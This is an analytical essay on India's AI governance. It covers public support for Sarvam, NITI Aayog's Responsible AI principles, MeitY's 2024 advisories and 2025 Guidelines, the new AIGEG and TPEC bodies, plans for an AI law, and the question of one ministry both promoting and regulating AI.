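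Many people online objected, because Sarvam was the best-known company in India's push to develop its own AI and had received preferential access to GPUs. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan agreed that a company with public support should have to account for the technology it was expected to develop. But they put more of the blame on government policy, arguing that the state had picked a few companies to support without building the wider industry those companies need.

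The government denied that Sarvam had misused the Mission's support. It said the support was for developing Indian models and the company's commercial services were separate, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sarvam said its commercial platform ran on GPUs bought with private investment.

If Sarvam is right about the GPUs, it has not used subsidised computing time to serve Chinese models, but public support for one part of a company leaves it with more private money for the rest. The government's answer also implies that the Mission did not limit what else a supported company could sell, which many of the critics were unhappy about.

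The service lets Indian companies run Chinese models on computers in India, without having to send their data to China. Sarvam can also earn money from customers who would not have chosen its own model. But India would still depend on foreign companies to keep releasing good models for free.

The government may also come to own part of Sarvam. In June 2026 it was set to take a 1–2% stake in return for the subsidised computing, through instruments that convert into shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. At Sarvam's $1.5 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $15–30 million, and part of its value would now depend on how well Sarvam sells access to Chinese models.

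## Who writes the rules, and what NITI Aayog still does

The IndiaAI Mission lets MeitY spend money on companies such as Sarvam, but gives it no power to regulate them. Rules for AI were developed separately. NITI Aayog led the early work and published its principles for AI in February 2021, a few months after it lost its bid to run the national programme.

### NITI Aayog's Responsible AI papers

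The seven principles in NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021) are safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and the protection of "positive human values". Governments and companies elsewhere had published similar lists, but NITI Aayog derived its own from India's Constitution. It cited Supreme Court judgments that put constitutional values above prevailing social morality, including the 2018 decision that decriminalised gay sex.

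That gave the principles some legal weight where the government itself uses AI, because a citizen who loses a benefit because of a biased system can already go to court over the right to equality. They carried less weight with private companies, since most fundamental rights in the Constitution bind mainly the state. NITI Aayog also limited the paper to "narrow" AI, systems for specific tasks such as cancer screening. The paper came out almost two years before ChatGPT and the general-purpose chatbots that followed it.

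In August 2021, NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021) took up enforcement and proposed stricter regulation for systems with greater potential for harm. The government would make responsible practices compulsory for systems likely to cause harm or violate fundamental rights, and leave low-risk systems to self-regulation. Where the risk was unclear, companies would first try their products in a "sandbox", a controlled trial supervised by a regulator. The existing regulators of finance, health and other sectors would keep their responsibilities.

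Satish and Syal also proposed a Council for Ethics and Technology, an independent advisory body covering the whole digital sector. It would help regulators write AI policies, carry out research and draft model guidelines. The council would have given the government advice from outside the ministry that promotes the technology industry, though it could not have punished anyone. The government does not appear to have set it up.

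NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All*, a November 2022 discussion paper, applied the principles to facial recognition. Its example was Digi Yatra, which lets passengers pass through airports by face scan.

### Two advisories in March 2024

MeitY's first attempt at a rule for AI models lasted two weeks. On 1 March 2024, six days before the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the ministry sent platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to people in India. Start-ups and investors objected, and MeitY's junior minister at the time, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the advisory was meant only for large platforms.

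On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with one that dropped the demand for permission. Platforms could now release such models if they labelled the output as possibly unreliable. The Information Technology Act has no licensing system for AI models, so it was never clear what MeitY could have done to a company that ignored the first version, beyond arguing that the company had lost its protection from liability for users' content.

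### The committees behind the 2025 Guidelines

The Principal Scientific Adviser, whose office had handled the 2019 dispute between NITI Aayog and MeitY, was already leading a slower effort. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group on AI, chaired by the adviser, and the group formed a subcommittee on governance. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report for comment and extended the deadline by a month, to 27 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation* (2025). The consultation received more than 2,500 submissions.

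In July 2025 MeitY appointed a second committee to review the comments and write the final version. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired it. Of the eleven people named in MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), five worked for or advised MeitY or its IndiaAI division, and two were fellows of NITI Aayog. The Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, unveiled the Guidelines on 5 November 2025 and summed up their spirit as "Do No Harm", according to MeitY (2025).

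The Guidelines also contain seven principles, but Ravindran's committee adapted them from an August 2025 report for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank. The committee cited a NITI Aayog paper on data sharing but none of the Responsible AI papers. Fairness, accountability and safety appear on both NITI Aayog's list and the new one. NITI Aayog had also named privacy as a principle, but none of the new principles has it in the title. The committee added "Innovation over Restraint", by which it meant that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, other things being equal.

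Even so, much of NITI Aayog's approach survived. The committee wanted existing regulators to govern AI in their own sectors, with heavier duties for riskier uses, and it recommended sandboxes. Ravindran had contributed to both of NITI Aayog's 2021 papers, according to CeRAI, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, so he may have brought some of these ideas with him. But regulators in other countries had similar ideas, and the committee reviewed their work too.

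The committee saw no need for a separate AI law at that stage. It preferred to enforce existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime, and to amend them where AI exposed a gap. For example, the Information Technology Act doesn't make clear which duties fall on the developer of a model and which on the company that deploys it. The Guidelines are not binding. Companies would adopt extra safeguards voluntarily and report failures to a national database without fear of penalties. Regulators could later make some of the voluntary measures compulsory.

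The committee looked for technical advice to the AI Safety Institute, which the government had announced in January 2025 as part of the Mission. The institute's job is to test AI systems for risks, draft standards and represent India in the international network of such institutes. Enforcement stays with the regulators, so the institute cannot order a company to submit a model for testing or to withdraw it. The Mission's small budget for its Safe and Trusted AI pillar also limits the institute's work. Nadkarni (2026) reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the pillar was supporting 13 research projects by late July, on subjects such as bias, privacy and deepfake detection.

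### The AI Governance and Economic Group

Ravindran's committee described MeitY as responsible for AI adoption and regulation, and listed NITI Aayog as an advisory body. It recommended a small permanent group under the Principal Scientific Adviser to coordinate the ministries. On 13 April 2026, MeitY created a version of this group, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). The order, MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), differs from the proposal in several ways.

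| | Proposal, November 2025 | Order, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | MeitY's minister |
| Vice-chair | None | MeitY's junior minister |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, home affairs, external affairs, science and technology, telecommunications | MeitY, economic affairs, science and technology, telecommunications |
| Regulators | Telecom, competition and data protection regulators, and sector bodies such as the RBI | None |
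| Advisers | NITI Aayog, Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser | NITI Aayog's chief executive, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser |
| National Security Council Secretariat | Not included | One representative |

The Principal Scientific Adviser, who doesn't run the IndiaAI Mission, could have been a fairly neutral chair. MeitY's minister is responsible for the Mission, and the ministry has three of the ten seats, held by the minister, the junior minister and the secretary. No minister from another ministry is a member. NITI Aayog's chief executive has a seat but no special role.

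The regulators' absence is harder to understand, because the government expects them to do most of the enforcement. AIGEG is meant to coordinate their policies, yet it can discuss AI in banking without anyone from the RBI present. It can invite regulators or write to them, but that is weaker than membership.

MeitY's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) calls AIGEG India's "central institutional mechanism" for AI governance policy, but the group's legal basis is modest. MeitY created it by office memorandum with the approval of its own minister, who cannot take powers from other ministries that way. If the health ministry refused to change a rule, AIGEG could not overrule it. A future minister could change the group's members or abolish it with another memorandum.

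Six of AIGEG's nine terms of reference repeat the committee's proposal almost word for word. They include coordinating policy, studying risks and gaps in the law, and promoting the use of AI in important sectors. The other three are new and deal mainly with the economy. AIGEG is to draw up a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, assess the effects on jobs in advance, and sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

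The sorting depends on whether India has the data, skills and laws that a use requires, and whether workers could adjust to it. There might be plenty of data for a tool that reads X-rays but too few trained staff to check its results, which would make it a candidate for a pilot. In 2021, Satish and Syal had proposed sorting AI systems by the harm they could do. Under AIGEG's criteria, by contrast, a fairly safe system could end up in "defer" because it would put many people out of work.

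MeitY attached no legal consequences to these labels. The labels could guide which projects the government funds, but a private company could go ahead with a "defer" use unless a law prohibited it.

The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), which MeitY created on the same day, advises AIGEG on new AI capabilities, risks, foreign policies and diplomacy. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) lists MeitY's secretary as chair. The other listed members are Ravindran and the director of IIT Gandhinagar, along with representatives of three industry bodies: Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India (which Nasscom founded) and MAIT, the hardware makers' association.

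Ravindran's committee had also wanted experts in law, public administration and national security. Half of TPEC's members represent industry, and no seat is reserved for a lawyer, a trade union or a consumer group. TPEC is only advisory, and Tech Observer noted that final decisions rest with AIGEG and the ministries. But MeitY's secretary chairs TPEC and is also the member who convenes AIGEG, so the ministry has considerable control over what AIGEG hears.

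### Towards an AI law

On 19 December 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha that a single AI law for all sectors was not needed at that stage. By late April 2026, however, officials expected AIGEG to push for one legal framework covering every AI company that offers services in India, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026).

Vaishnaw, MeitY's minister, said in an interview on 11 June that India needed a new law because AI had changed so much since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000, Nadkarni reported. On 9 July the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, said MeitY would begin consultations and drafting.

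On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days. It would "form the basis for the regulations on AI", but he also said that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to do much of the work, Business Standard reported. He favoured a "techno-legal" approach, which means building legal requirements into the technology. For example, a system might release a person's data only after recording their consent, so a company could not skip that step.

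Vaishnaw also said that only companies on an approved government list could bid for AI projects in central and state departments. Satish and Syal had recommended in 2021 that the government use its purchasing to enforce responsible AI. The similarity is weak evidence that they influenced the policy, since the two are five years apart and purchasing rules are a fairly obvious way for a government to control its own use of AI.

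On 23 October Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) treated this as a change in the government's position, although he had said much the same in June. He set out no draft obligations and gave no date beyond "the coming weeks".

The 30 days ended on 7 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the consultation paper was late, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. A delay of a few weeks is reasonable if the ministry is rethinking its proposals, but advanced models will keep changing, so MeitY could give the same reason next year.

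### Rules from regulators and courts

Other bodies are acting without waiting for the law. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026) covers the competition, securities and banking regulators alongside MeitY and its national computer emergency team, CERT-In. CERT-In already requires organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours, and Ravindran's committee noted that this rule covers AI systems in cloud services and critical infrastructure.

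In finance, the RBI is writing more detailed AI rules than MeitY. In early June 2026 it gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of weaknesses in their defences against cyber risks from the most advanced AI models. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing the risks of the models that banks use, including AI bought from outside suppliers. Banks have to take this seriously because the RBI supervises them and can penalise them.

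Judges are also deciding questions that the government has left open. Ravindran's committee suggested amending copyright law so that developers could train large models. On 24 July 2026, before any such amendment, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI temporary relief against OpenAI. It found, at this preliminary stage, that storing ANI's work for training fell under an existing exception to copyright.

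### The Cabinet Secretariat's list and NITI Aayog's recent work

The Cabinet Secretariat, which coordinates the ministries and works under the Prime Minister, has become involved in deciding where the government should use AI. After the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, it listed 762 problems across 62 ministries and departments that AI might help solve, according to EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026). The problems range from public administration to sector-specific needs.

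That is about 12 problems per ministry or department, and 30 times the number of applied projects that the IndiaAI Mission set out to support. MeitY told Parliament about the list in July but gave no timetable for choosing projects, so the list is still closer to a survey than a programme. When the government wanted ideas from every ministry, the body that already coordinates them all collected the ideas. NITI Aayog might have expected that job under its 2015 mandate to provide a platform for issues between departments.

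NITI Aayog now does much of its AI work through its Frontier Tech Hub, which studies new technologies and helps states use them. In September 2025 it published a report estimating that faster adoption of AI could add $500–600 billion to India's GDP by 2035. It also launched a collection of examples for states to copy and an initiative to help 50 less developed districts and blocks use such technologies. These efforts rely on persuasion, and a state that wants to copy an example still has to find most of the money and staff itself.

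In a second report, in October 2025, NITI Aayog thought AI could create up to four million jobs in five years if India trained people for them, and it proposed a national AI Talent Mission to train them. Six months later, MeitY assigned AIGEG to assess AI's effects on employment and prepare transition plans, and gave NITI Aayog's chief executive a seat in the group.

So a ministry took up the problem, but the order that created AIGEG did not include a talent mission. NITI Aayog may not deserve much of the credit for AIGEG's new tasks. The Economic Survey, which the Chief Economic Adviser's office writes each year for the finance ministry, had also called for a body to align the use of AI with labour market conditions. MeitY then added the Chief Economic Adviser to AIGEG, which Ravindran's committee had not suggested, so the Survey is a more likely source for the tasks.

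### Should one ministry promote AI and regulate it?

MeitY now funds Indian AI companies, leads the group that coordinates AI policy and is drafting the AI law. The officials who told Aryan that AIGEG would seek a legal framework also expected it to focus funding on a few uses in health care, agriculture and education, with measurable results in 12 to 18 months.

There are practical reasons for having one ministry both promote and regulate AI. India has few officials who understand AI well, and splitting them between a promoter and a regulator could leave both short of expertise. A ministry that works with developers every day is more likely to notice when a rule is unworkable. MPs can also hold one minister responsible if the balance between growth and safety goes wrong, whereas two bodies could blame each other.

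The case against MeitY writing the rules is that it has a stake in the success of the companies it would regulate. The ministry reports its progress in GPUs, models and start-ups, and a strict rule could reduce all three. In June, the government was also preparing to take a small share in Sarvam. If MeitY later had to decide how much liability developers should bear for harmful output, its decision would affect the value of that share.

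The two advisories of March 2024 support both sides to some extent. MeitY's closeness to industry helped it correct a badly designed rule within two weeks. But a company that wanted to weaken a well-designed rule would use the same channels, and people harmed by AI systems have no comparable access to the ministry.

India had a similar problem with telephones in the 1990s, when the Department of Telecommunications ran most of the network and regulated the private companies starting to compete with it. Parliament created a separate telecom regulator in 1997. MeitY's conflict of interest is milder because it doesn't sell AI services to the public, and because the RBI and other sector regulators already limit its control. As long as most AI guidance is voluntary, there is also little enforcement for the conflict to distort.

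A law with penalties would make the conflict more serious. MeitY could still draft such a law, since it has the expertise, but investigations and fines would be better handled by a body that does not fund AI companies and whose members the minister cannot easily remove. The Council for Ethics and Technology that NITI Aayog proposed in 2021 would have been independent, but it would have needed much stronger powers to do this job.
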